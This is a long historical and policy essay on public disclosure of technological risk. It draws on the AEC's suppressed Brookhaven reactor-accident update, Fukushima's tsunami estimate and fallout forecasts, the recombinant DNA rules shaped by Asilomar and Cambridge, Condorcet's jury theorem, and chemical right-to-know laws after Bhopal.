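| Deaths in the worst case | 3,400 | 45,000, in one estimate that Brookhaven left out of its draft |
| Property damage in the worst case | About $7 billion | $17 billion |
| What the public received | The study, in 1957 | A letter without damage figures in 1965, and the update itself in 1973 |

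Brookhaven declined to estimate the probability, so the AEC hired the Planning Research Corporation to do it. American reactors of various types had by then run for a combined 1,500 years without a catastrophe. From this record, the firm concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor per year. This limit was high mainly because the record was short. If the true chance were one in 500, there would be about a 5 percent chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe. The record made a higher chance implausible, but it could not show how much lower the true chance was.

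One estimate put the odds of a major accident at one in 500 per reactor per year. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, notes that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year. A second estimate relied more on judgment and gave odds so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff considered both estimates useless.

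### The recorded reasons for withholding it

Walker had full access to the AEC's files, where the recorded reasons for withholding the estimates are mostly about public opinion. Stanley Szawlewicz, an official in the division that developed civilian reactors, wrote to colleagues that opponents would ignore anything the AEC said about how unlikely the worst case was. The commissioners feared that the figures would seriously slow the growth of nuclear power. Delegates at an American Nuclear Society meeting wanted the AEC to abandon the update, arguing that people had quoted the 1957 report out of context more often than in context.

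Other objections were scientific. William Cottrell, who coordinated nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, complained that Brookhaven had left out his group's experiments, which he thought would have greatly reduced the estimated damage. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, questioned the point of a report based on assumptions it considered so unrealistic.

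The AEC's case for extending Price-Anderson insurance made the problem worse. If Brookhaven assumed that the safety systems and the containment would work, it would estimate so little damage outside the plant that companies would hardly need the insurance. Assuming that they would fail would make the extension easy to justify, but it might turn the public against reactors.

The AEC withheld the updated figures mainly to avoid opposition, as one would expect from the publicity argument. Nobody in Walker's account worried that a saboteur or a foreign government would use them. The AEC's fear of opposition had some basis, since Time magazine later judged that the 1957 figures had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. The update also contained no vital new insight for engineers. But opponents of the proposed plants in New York City and California had rarely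 mentioned the 1957 study, and the AEC could have published its doubts about the new figures alongside them.

Clifford Beck, the AEC official in charge of the update, at first proposed publishing a short summary without damage figures, followed some months later by a technical report containing them. John Palfrey, one of the five commissioners, also argued for publication. The AEC was then considering reactors inside large cities, and Palfrey told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on city residents but too large for reactor companies to bear. He said they would "look still worse" if they also hid the Brookhaven reports.

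In June 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. He wrote that a major accident had become less likely, that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study, and that both points strengthened the case for extending Price-Anderson.

The AEC then had to keep the study secret. Ramey persuaded the editors of the trade journal *Nucleonics* not to print anything about it. When David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that no new report was "in existence or contemplated". Pesonen did not believe him, and that October he accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing the study. The agency answered inquiries by repeating Palfrey's denial.

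### Why telling the government did little

The update reached both officials and the industry. Beck sent the drafts on probability and damage to the Atomic Industrial Forum's safety committee and asked its advice on how much to publish. The people who would live near the reactors did not see the drafts, and neither did most of the legislators who would vote on the insurance.

The Joint Committee was supposed to supervise the AEC, but it was a poor check on this decision. Seaborg showed Holifield a draft of the letter before sending it, and Holifield approved it. Two months later the committee unanimously recommended extending Price-Anderson for ten years, and Congress agreed by a large majority. The AEC had told the committee that its damage estimate had risen, but not by how much, so legislators could not compare the $560 million fund with the estimated $17 billion in damage.

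The coal lobby had a reason to demand that number, since it still opposed the insurance. But in the spring of 1965 it reached an informal understanding with the AEC, under which the agency would stop attacking coal over air pollution and the coal industry would stop attacking nuclear power over safety. Walker could not establish whether the AEC made the deal with the update in mind. At the hearings that June, the coal representatives mentioned the study only once, in passing.

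Congress had made the AEC both promoter and regulator from the start, so the industry did not have to capture it. Giving the agency more accurate figures could not remove the conflict between those roles, and Walker concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development compromised its work as a regulator.

Officials kept working on safety. In 1966 the AEC's safety advisers realized that a melting core in the newest reactors might breach the containment building. The AEC then demanded more reliable emergency cooling and more backup systems, and its draft design rules grew from about two dozen to 70. But it also softened a proposed rule that the containment must survive a complete failure of the emergency cooling, and it moved research money away from the study of molten cores. Experts could defend focusing on either preventing a meltdown or containing one, but without the Brookhaven figures,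 outsiders had a poorer idea of how much depended on the choice.

Outside pressure eventually changed the AEC's position. The agency did not give Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska the update he requested, but it promised him an entirely new study. The Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, pressed the AEC to justify its claim that the worst accidents were too improbable to include in environmental reviews, and began its own risk study. The EPA could not force the AEC to analyze those accidents, but unlike the Joint Committee, it had no stake in promoting reactors. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue for the update. The AEC's leaders decided they had no choice but to release it, eight years after Congress had extended the insurance.

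### The Rasmussen report and the Lewis review

The new study, which became WASH-1400, began partly as public relations. One senior AEC official hoped it would "bury" WASH-740. The agency chose Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the new study and estimate the odds of accidents as well as the damage they would cause.

His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures of individual parts can combine to make the whole system fail. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and each has a one in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. But if both pumps draw power from the same cable, and that cable fails one time in 1,000, the cable is the main danger, and a third pump on it would barely help.

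In May 1973 Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a core meltdown with serious health effects. In its August 1974 draft, after detailed work, the team estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, or one every 170 years on average for a fleet of 100 reactors. The team still expected the harm to the public to be low. But most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems at once, while the AEC had concentrated on large, sudden breakdowns.

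By then Congress had decided to abolish the AEC and make a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), responsible for safety. The NRC published the final report in 1975. The executive summary compared reactor accidents with familiar hazards such as plane crashes and presented the very low odds with far more confidence than the data allowed. Critics attacked it so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review panel under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to the NRC's history page, *The Reactor Safety Study*, the panel praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones". After the panel reported in 1978, the NRC disowned the summary and told its staff to use the method cautiously.

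Two months after the NRC's decision, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down following a small loss of coolant and mistakes by its operators. Rasmussen's team had identified both as important sources of risk. Official inquiries called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important in licensing, rule-making and deciding what to inspect.

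The Rasmussen report and the unpublished Brookhaven update both contained unreliable numbers that people could easily misuse. Because the NRC published the Rasmussen report, outside scientists could find its errors and separate them from the parts worth keeping. Cottrell's criticisms of the Brookhaven update reached only a small group, most of whom had an interest in keeping the study quiet.

### Fukushima's tsunami estimate

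Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was not independent, because it belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where four of the six reactors stood on ground about 10 meters above the sea.

In 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts concluded that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake could cause a tsunami reaching about 15.7 meters at the plant. Its managers doubted the panel's conclusion, and they asked a civil engineering society to study the question instead of building defenses against a tsunami of that height.

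TEPCO reported the estimate to NISA on March 7, 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off most of the electricity its cooling systems needed, and three reactors melted down.

NISA could do almost nothing in four days, but it had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off the power, and it had not made TEPCO fix the problem. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, by the government's own Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, found both TEPCO and NISA insufficiently prepared for tsunamis and severe accidents.

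A separate inquiry set up by Japan's parliament, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, was harsher. In the passage that beSpacific's *Report* reproduces, the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It wrote that they had "effectively betrayed the nation's right to be safe from nuclear accidents". It traced the root causes to how the whole system worked rather than to the competence of particular people.

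If TEPCO had published the estimate in 2008, seismologists could have debated its premise in public, and nearby towns could have asked why so much emergency power equipment was in basements. That might not have produced a large seawall within three years, but waterproofing a few rooms or putting a spare generator on higher ground would have been much quicker.

### Fallout forecasts and the cost of evacuating

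After the accident, Japanese officials had a second set of information that residents lacked. SPEEDI, a government computer system, was designed to predict how radioactive material would spread, using the weather, the terrain and measurements of a plant's emissions. Those measurements were not available, so operators used an assumed release instead. The resulting maps could suggest which way the material would blow but not how large a dose people would receive.

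On March 14, the government gave SPEEDI forecasts to the US military, which was helping with the disaster response. It first published a SPEEDI map on March 23. By then, many people from the town of Namie had fled northwest to the district of Tsushima, and the heaviest fallout had drifted in the same direction.

Officials had some reason to hesitate. A forecast based on an assumed release can be badly wrong, and people might have mistaken it for a measurement. It would have been a poor guide for setting the first evacuation zones. But even a rough indication of the wind's direction could have helped families who had already decided to leave choose a road. The government could have published the maps with a plain warning about the missing data. It is hard to see why residents should have had to wait nine days longer than a foreign military for the same forecasts.

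The deaths caused by the evacuation are the best evidence for being careful with warnings. Fukushima Prefecture has recognized more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, mostly of elderly people, from causes such as interrupted medical care, exhaustion and the strain of long displacement. The earthquake and tsunami directly killed fewer people in the prefecture, roughly 1,600. By 2018, Japan's government had attributed one death to radiation from the accident, that of a plant worker with lung cancer.

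These figures show that a warning can lead to deaths if the people who receive it have no safe way to act on it. Frail patients suffered most, and dozens from hospitals and care homes near the plant died during or soon after hurried transfers. The figures do not show that the evacuation was a mistake, because some of the 2,300 had lost their homes to the tsunami and would have had to move anyway, and the evacuation helped keep the radiation toll low.

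Secrecy would not have protected those patients, because the government had to order an evacuation once the reactors were failing. Arranging suitable vehicles, staff to travel with the patients and somewhere for them to go takes time. A hospital that had known in 2008 that a tsunami might disable the plant could have started planning then. Better fallout forecasts might also have allowed some patients to stay indoors until proper transport arrived. Research on whether ordinary people panic when they hear a warning comes later, with the false alarms.

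Japanese courts have ruled on whether TEPCO's executives should have acted on the 15.7-meter estimate. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two former vice presidents, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, in a criminal case over the deaths of more than 40 people, most of them hospital patients who died after the evacuation. In June 2025, in a separate suit by TEPCO shareholders, the Tokyo High Court overturned a 2022 judgment that had ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. Both courts held that the executives did not have strong enough grounds to foresee such a tsunami.

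These rulings limit personal liability for failing to prevent the accident, but they leave open whether TEPCO should have told the public about the estimate. A forecast can be too uncertain to justify closing a power station and still be solid enough to share with nearby towns, because telling a hospital to plan for an evacuation does little harm if a tsunami never comes.

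## Recombinant DNA: how public input shaped the rules

In 1974, eleven American biologists published a warning about their own research. They could now make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA out of one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. The research had not harmed anyone, but nobody knew whether it would. Because the warning was public, it eventually reached people the biologists had not meant to consult, including the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts.

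### A warning from the people doing the work

The first objection to recombinant DNA experiments was private. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One of his students described the plan at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, phoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn.

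By 1973 the technique was much easier. At a conference in New Hampshire that June, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described an enzyme that could splice DNA from different sources. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and to publish the letter. Singer and Soll (1973), the conference's chairs, wrote that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked the Academy to set up a committee.

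The Academy chose Berg to lead the committee. In July 1974 the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which became known as the Berg letter. The committee asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

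The signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile experiments might be delayed or abandoned. Boyer and Cohen, who were among those with the most to lose from a pause, both signed. Cohen's motives were reportedly mixed. He had learned that nobody at the committee's planning meeting was a plasmid expert, and he feared that the committee would single out his field. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed, although it was voluntary.

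### Who was at Asilomar

About 150 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. Berg had settled the guest list. Most of those attending were leading molecular biologists. Roughly 90 were American, and the others came from 12 countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended, so their readers could not respond while the scientists were still deciding.

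The conference's guest list had gaps. When one panel proposed safety rules, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked which of its members had handled germs that could cause an epidemic. They admitted they had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, was concerned that there were no ecologists with a global view. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the research wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. Participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter at the conference.

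The organizers also kept the agenda narrow. GMWatch (2025), a campaign site, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the conference excluded human genetic engineering and possible abuses of the research. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces the same change in the wider American debate, which moved in the mid-1970s from the ethics of altering people to accidents in laboratories and who should regulate them. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) argues that the conference understood the threat of biological weapons less well because Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against them, was absent. The omission is striking because the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month later (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

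A narrow agenda made agreement possible in three and a half days, and the lawyers helped too. On the third evening they described how injured workers might sue, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to produce their own agreement. The next day they approved a provisional statement by a show of hands, with four or five opposed. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the Berg letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without the strict categories that one panel had proposed.

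*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, to be matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench at the lowest level to working behind air locks and showering on the way out at the highest. Riskier experiments also needed weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory, so that a leak would do less damage. A few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins, had to wait. Precautions would be strictest at the start and change as scientists learned more.

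The NIH, which paid for much of the research, quickly adopted the statement as interim rules. Its advisory committee drafted fuller guidelines in July 1975 and received many critical letters, most complaining that the draft was too lax. The committee appointed a new subcommittee to revise it, and in December voted item by item on three competing versions. The NIH released the final guidelines on June 23, 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4.

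### Cambridge asks its own questions

In February 1976, Harvard University, which wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, placed a notice of a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified advertisements. Scheffler found in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) that the notice mentioned renovating space for work on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. Harvard had technically told the public, but residents would have needed to know a good deal of biology to recognize the risk from the notice.

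Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councilor to observe the university's review. On June 8 a weekly newspaper, the *Boston Phoenix*, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". One of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed it. Vellucci knew little about molecular biology but had been fighting Harvard for years and once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking.

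The first council hearing took place on the day the NIH released its guidelines. Vellucci asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town than in a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most densely populated cities. Scheffler credits him with turning a question of national research policy into one of local public health, where cities had broad legal powers. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. At the second hearing, on July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, later extended by three months.

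It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The City of Cambridge (1976) announced the members in a letter from its manager, James Sullivan, who explained how he had chosen them. He rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones who disagreed, and it would be hard to find any without a fixed opinion. He instead appointed residents, including the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a nurse, a nun on a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, who studied science policy at Tufts University.

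The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It cross-examined experts and operated much like a jury. Its members did not depend on the research for their careers, and they reported that they had not weighed whether universities might lose money or staff. They concluded unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions.

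Most of those precautions became law in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added several requirements to the federal rules:

- P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to at least a set standard, which the NIH called EK2.
- Laboratories had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to look for escaped organisms in their workers, including in the intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
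- Each university's safety committee needed a community member with no ties to the university.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect the laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.
- Experiments riskier than P3 with EK2 bacteria were illegal in Cambridge. If the NIH later lowered the precautions for an experiment, the city committee still had to approve it.

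Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci first proposed a complete ban. When that failed, he joined the other eight councilors in voting for the ordinance. The Harvard Crimson reported that Meselson and the biologist George Wald, who disagreed about the research, were both impressed by the board's work.

The public did not overturn the experts' main conclusion, and nobody can show that the extra precautions prevented an illness. The precautions also hindered research. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an organizer of Asilomar, complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade work the NIH allowed. Until Harvard finished its laboratory, its biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or farther away. But the residents had asked who would notice if the containment failed, and the ordinance required the laboratories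 to take specific steps to detect a failure.

### Information feedback, step by step

Disclosure can improve rules through information feedback, in which an informed public gives lawmakers knowledge, preferences and corrections they would otherwise lack. The recombinant DNA case includes every step of this process, so it clearly shows which steps would be missing if a developer told only an agency.

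| Step | What happened with recombinant DNA | If the scientists had told only the NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The Berg letter appeared in a journal, and the Academy held a press conference | NIH officials and their advisers would have known |
| Outside scrutiny | Bacteriologists, dissenting biologists and journalists examined the claims | Only reviewers chosen by the NIH could have done so |
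| Comment and votes | Critics wrote to the NIH, residents spoke at hearings, and the council voted | This step disappears |
| Revised rule | The NIH rewrote its draft, and Cambridge added local precautions | The NIH could still have revised its rules, but with less reason to |
| New evidence | Published experiments and health monitoring let everyone reassess the risk | The NIH could have collected evidence, but outsiders could not have compared it with the original warning |

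Telling only the NIH might still have produced decent guidelines, since its scientific advisers did most of the drafting. But like the AEC, the agency promoted the work it was regulating, and it had no way of learning what only residents knew. In 1980, for example, the biotechnology company Biogen applied to open a laboratory in Cambridge. The reconvened review board discovered that many buildings near the site had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilize its waste before putting it down the drain.

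Residents also contributed their view of how much risk they would accept for research that mostly benefited other people, a preference that experiments could not supply. Hansson's point about the neighbors of a polluting industry applies here too. A national advisory committee could estimate the chance of an escape, but it had no special authority to decide that East Cambridge should bear that risk.

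New evidence then shaped the next round of rules. Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth concluded that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. More than 250 investigations in the United States and abroad found no sign of harm to people or the environment. The NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978. Some recent AI laws are likewise meant to generate evidence as well as restrict developers.

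The process has to be maintained. In 1978 Cambridge accidentally repealed its own ordinance, and by the following spring its biohazards committee had lost too many members to function. Biogen's application exposed the mistake, and the company worked with the city to restore the rules.

### When more voters reach better decisions

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 why a majority can be more reliable than the individuals in it. His jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. It assumes that each voter has the same chance, *p*, of being right, and that their errors are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely.

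With three voters and a *p* of 55 percent, the chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or about 17 percent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 41 percent. Adding the unrounded figures gives the majority a 57 percent chance of being right, slightly better than one person alone. For any odd number of voters, *n*, the calculation adds up the chances of every possible correct majority:

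P(majority is right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, that falls to about 16 percent.

Accurate disclosure can do a lot of good by raising each person's chance of being right from slightly below 50 percent to slightly above it. Misleading disclosure can do just as much damage, and the damage grows with the size of the electorate. If a developer's false reassurance or an activist's exaggeration leaves each voter with a 45 percent chance of being right, a board of nine will reach the right answer about 38 percent of the time, more than twice as often as a group of 101.

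A small group needs better information to be reliable. If nine people judge independently and each is right 55 percent of the time, their majority is right only 62 percent of the time. If evidence raises each person's chance to 70 percent, the majority is right 90 percent of the time. This is a reason to give a citizens' board months of testimony instead of asking for first impressions, though nobody measured how accurate the Cambridge board's members were.

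The weakest assumption is that voters judge independently. If 51 of the 101 voters adopt the opinion of one newspaper, they form a majority, and the whole group is right only as often as the newspaper is. Many people in Cambridge first heard of the dispute through the same alarming article, and the board's members heard the same testimony and then discussed it together. Discussion can spread errors as well as correct them. Residents could reduce the problem by hearing from opposing experts, which would have worked better at the council's hearings if Harvard had not arranged the speakers.

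The theorem also covers only part of what the city had to decide. It applies to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a bacterium can survive in a sewer, but whether the research is worth the remaining risk depends partly on values. A vote on whether to accept that risk can show lawmakers what people want, but not that they are right.

### Whose comments change the rules

US agencies usually have to publish proposed regulations and invite comments on them. Political scientists have tested whether the comments matter by comparing proposed rules with final ones. In *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch* (2006), Susan Webb Yackee examined 40 federal rules and found that agencies often changed them in the direction commenters wanted.

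In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analyzed about 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments and found that agencies tended to change their rules to suit business commenters but did not appear to do so for other groups. An earlier, smaller study, Marissa Martino Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), found no clear favoritism toward business, although companies and their associations sent most of the comments to two of the three agencies she examined.

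These studies cannot fully separate influence from agreement, because an agency may already have been planning the change a company requested. Businesses may also succeed because they send more detailed evidence. Even so, publishing a risk and inviting comments may mainly help those who can pay lawyers and engineers to reply. Cambridge addressed this by choosing ordinary residents, letting them hire consultants and giving them time to learn. A developer that wants to hear from the people it endangers, not only its competitors and suppliers, will probably need to do something similar.

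### Was the alarm premature?

None of the feared epidemics occurred. Watson came to regard the episode as a mistake, and by 1978 he had written a piece titled *Trying to Bury Asilomar*. Anderson complained soon after the conference that people with almost no experience of handling dangerous germs had spent it discussing hazards "not even known to exist". On this view, the scientists frightened the public and lost valuable time over an imagined danger.

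The objection is partly right. Some warnings in Cambridge went far beyond the evidence. A letter from a residents' committee, for example, suggested that death from DNA research might be worse than death in a nuclear accident. Useful medicines were also at stake. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that genetically engineered microbes now make insulin, which a permanent ban on the technique would have prevented. False alarms can also make people less willing to believe the next warning.

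But the Berg letter itself was carefully worded. It stated that little data was available, limited the moratorium to particular experiments, and asked for a meeting, which ended the moratorium about seven months later. The scientists who signed it could not have waited for proof, because the experiments that would provide it were the ones that worried them. Fredrickson argues that Asilomar should be judged by what the participants knew in 1975, not by the later absence of harm or the later benefits. By that standard, a short pause was reasonable, and the case for keeping strict rules until the end of 1978 is weaker.

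Defenders of the scientists also reply that openness earned the public's trust. The best evidence comes from the companies that arrived later. In 1980 Biogen's vice president of finance acknowledged that Cambridge had the strictest rules in the country but said he still preferred it because the political battle there was over. The Genetics Institute tried neighboring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981, and a founder's offer to swallow anything the laboratory made did not impress them. The city seemed ready to consider a ban, so the company dropped the site. It opened a laboratory in Boston after another dispute, then moved to Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules.

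Trust is only part of the explanation. Both companies wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and Cambridge wanted jobs and taxes. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled that Vellucci wanted the company to come but privately promised to "roast" him at a public hearing. When a fire alarm went off at Biogen, firefighters refused to go inside because they feared what was in the laboratories. Scheffler's evidence supports predictability more strongly than trust. Companies and their lenders valued rules that were unlikely to change suddenly, even when the rules were strict.

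The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* gave a harsher assessment in 2025, the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. It argues that letting scientists govern themselves may win acceptance for a while but has since produced "reactive distrust". This can be reconciled with the Cambridge evidence, because the complaint is about a conference where scientists chose the participants and the questions, while the gains in Cambridge came after residents had questioned the experts and helped write the rules.

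The anniversary meeting was meant to correct some of the original meeting's omissions. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, its more than 300 participants included regulators, social scientists, artists and students, and biological weapons were on the agenda. Attendance was still by invitation, whereas Cambridge had opened its discussions to residents in 1976.

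## Chemical plants: publishing worst-case accident scenarios

Shortly after midnight on December 3, 1984, a tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, began leaking methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. About 40 tons escaped over the city, and thousands of people died within days. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. Few of the families living beside the plant knew what it stored, and the company had not taught them what to do in a leak. Breathing through a wet cloth would have given some protection, but many people ran, which made them inhale more gas.

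The local authorities were hardly better informed. Plant staff sounded the public siren only briefly, following a company procedure meant to avoid alarming neighbors over small leaks. They told the police by telephone that all was well. Hospital doctors did not know which gas had poisoned their patients or how to treat it. State officials did know of earlier trouble but let the plant keep running. A leak of another gas had killed a worker in 1981, and a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had been publishing warnings since 1982.

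Union Carbide made the same chemical in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a leak of other chemicals there sent more than a hundred people to hospital, and Americans began asking what their local plants stored.

### The right-to-know law of 1986

Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It sends different information to different recipients:

- A company that holds more than a set amount of an extremely hazardous substance must notify a state commission and a local emergency planning committee, on which officials, firefighters, health workers, journalists, residents and companies sit. The committee writes an emergency plan.
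- Each year the company must send those two bodies and the fire department an inventory of its hazardous chemicals. Residents can ask to see it, but the company can have the exact storage locations withheld.
- If a dangerous amount of a listed chemical escapes, the company must tell the state and local bodies immediately.
- Manufacturers with ten or more full-time employees must report how much of each listed chemical they release or send away as waste. The duty applies if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. These reports go to the state and to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes them as the Toxics Release Inventory.

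The inventory attracted little notice when Congress created it. The first figures, published in 1989, showed 22,000 facilities producing around 6 billion pounds of toxic substances, according to Beierle's *Environmental Information Disclosure*. Reported releases fell by 46 percent over the program's first 11 years. Beierle (2003) notes in *The Benefits and Costs of Environmental Information Disclosure* that this surprised many people, because the law only required companies to report their releases, not to limit them.

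### Did publication change what companies did?

One explanation is that the figures hurt companies' share prices. In *Pollution as News*, James Hamilton (1995) examined the first release, in June 1989. He used an event study, which estimates how a company's shares would have moved that day given the rest of the market, and attributes any difference from the actual movement to the news. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. Newspapers were also more likely to write about companies that reported higher pollution.

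In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most that day later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. This fits the idea that investors punished polluters and managers responded. But investors may have marked down the companies facing the largest cleanup bills or the strictest future rules, which would have had to cut emissions anyway. In a later review, *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001), Cohen accepted that the inventory had caused companies to improve but called the mechanism unsettled. Several studies of oil spills and prosecutions had found that share prices fell only by about the expected cost of fines and cleanup, with no further loss for damaged reputation.

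Some of the decline was also an artifact of the reporting rules. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and 9,900 the next, and half of it evaporates each year. Its releases fall by about 6 percent, but the public record shows a fall to zero because the factory no longer has to report once its use drops below 10,000 pounds. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts, and could put a facility in the wrong quarter of the state's rankings up to 45 percent of the time. If the same share applied nationally, which nobody has established, the 46 percent fall would shrink to about 28 percent, still a large change for a law that only required reporting.

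Other laws may deserve part of the credit for what remains. Linda Bui studied oil refineries in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* and concluded that people had overstated the inventory's effect and underestimated the benefits of ordinary limits on non-toxic pollutants. She thought the inventory's effect most likely came from state and local governments using the figures. The EPA's air office also used them to help write standards for toxic air pollution. Publication can therefore help officials as well as residents, because it lets agencies use information that another agency might otherwise have kept confidential.

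Companies also learned from having to measure. Massachusetts and New Jersey required them to trace chemicals through their plants and plan how to use less. Beierle cites a survey in which 70 percent of 434 companies said the planning had revealed ways to use less. In both states, much of the reduction in waste and releases came before anyone analyzed the data and made it widely available. This is good evidence for a duty to investigate, and suggests that some of the gains credited to public disclosure would have come from measurement alone.

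Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil offer the best-known general account of these mixed results in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure works when four steps follow in turn: people receive the information when they are already making a decision, they decide differently because of it, the company notices, and it responds by reducing the risk instead of, say, reclassifying it. One of their successful examples is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County post in the window. Diners see it as they choose where to eat, and owners soon notice if they lose customers.

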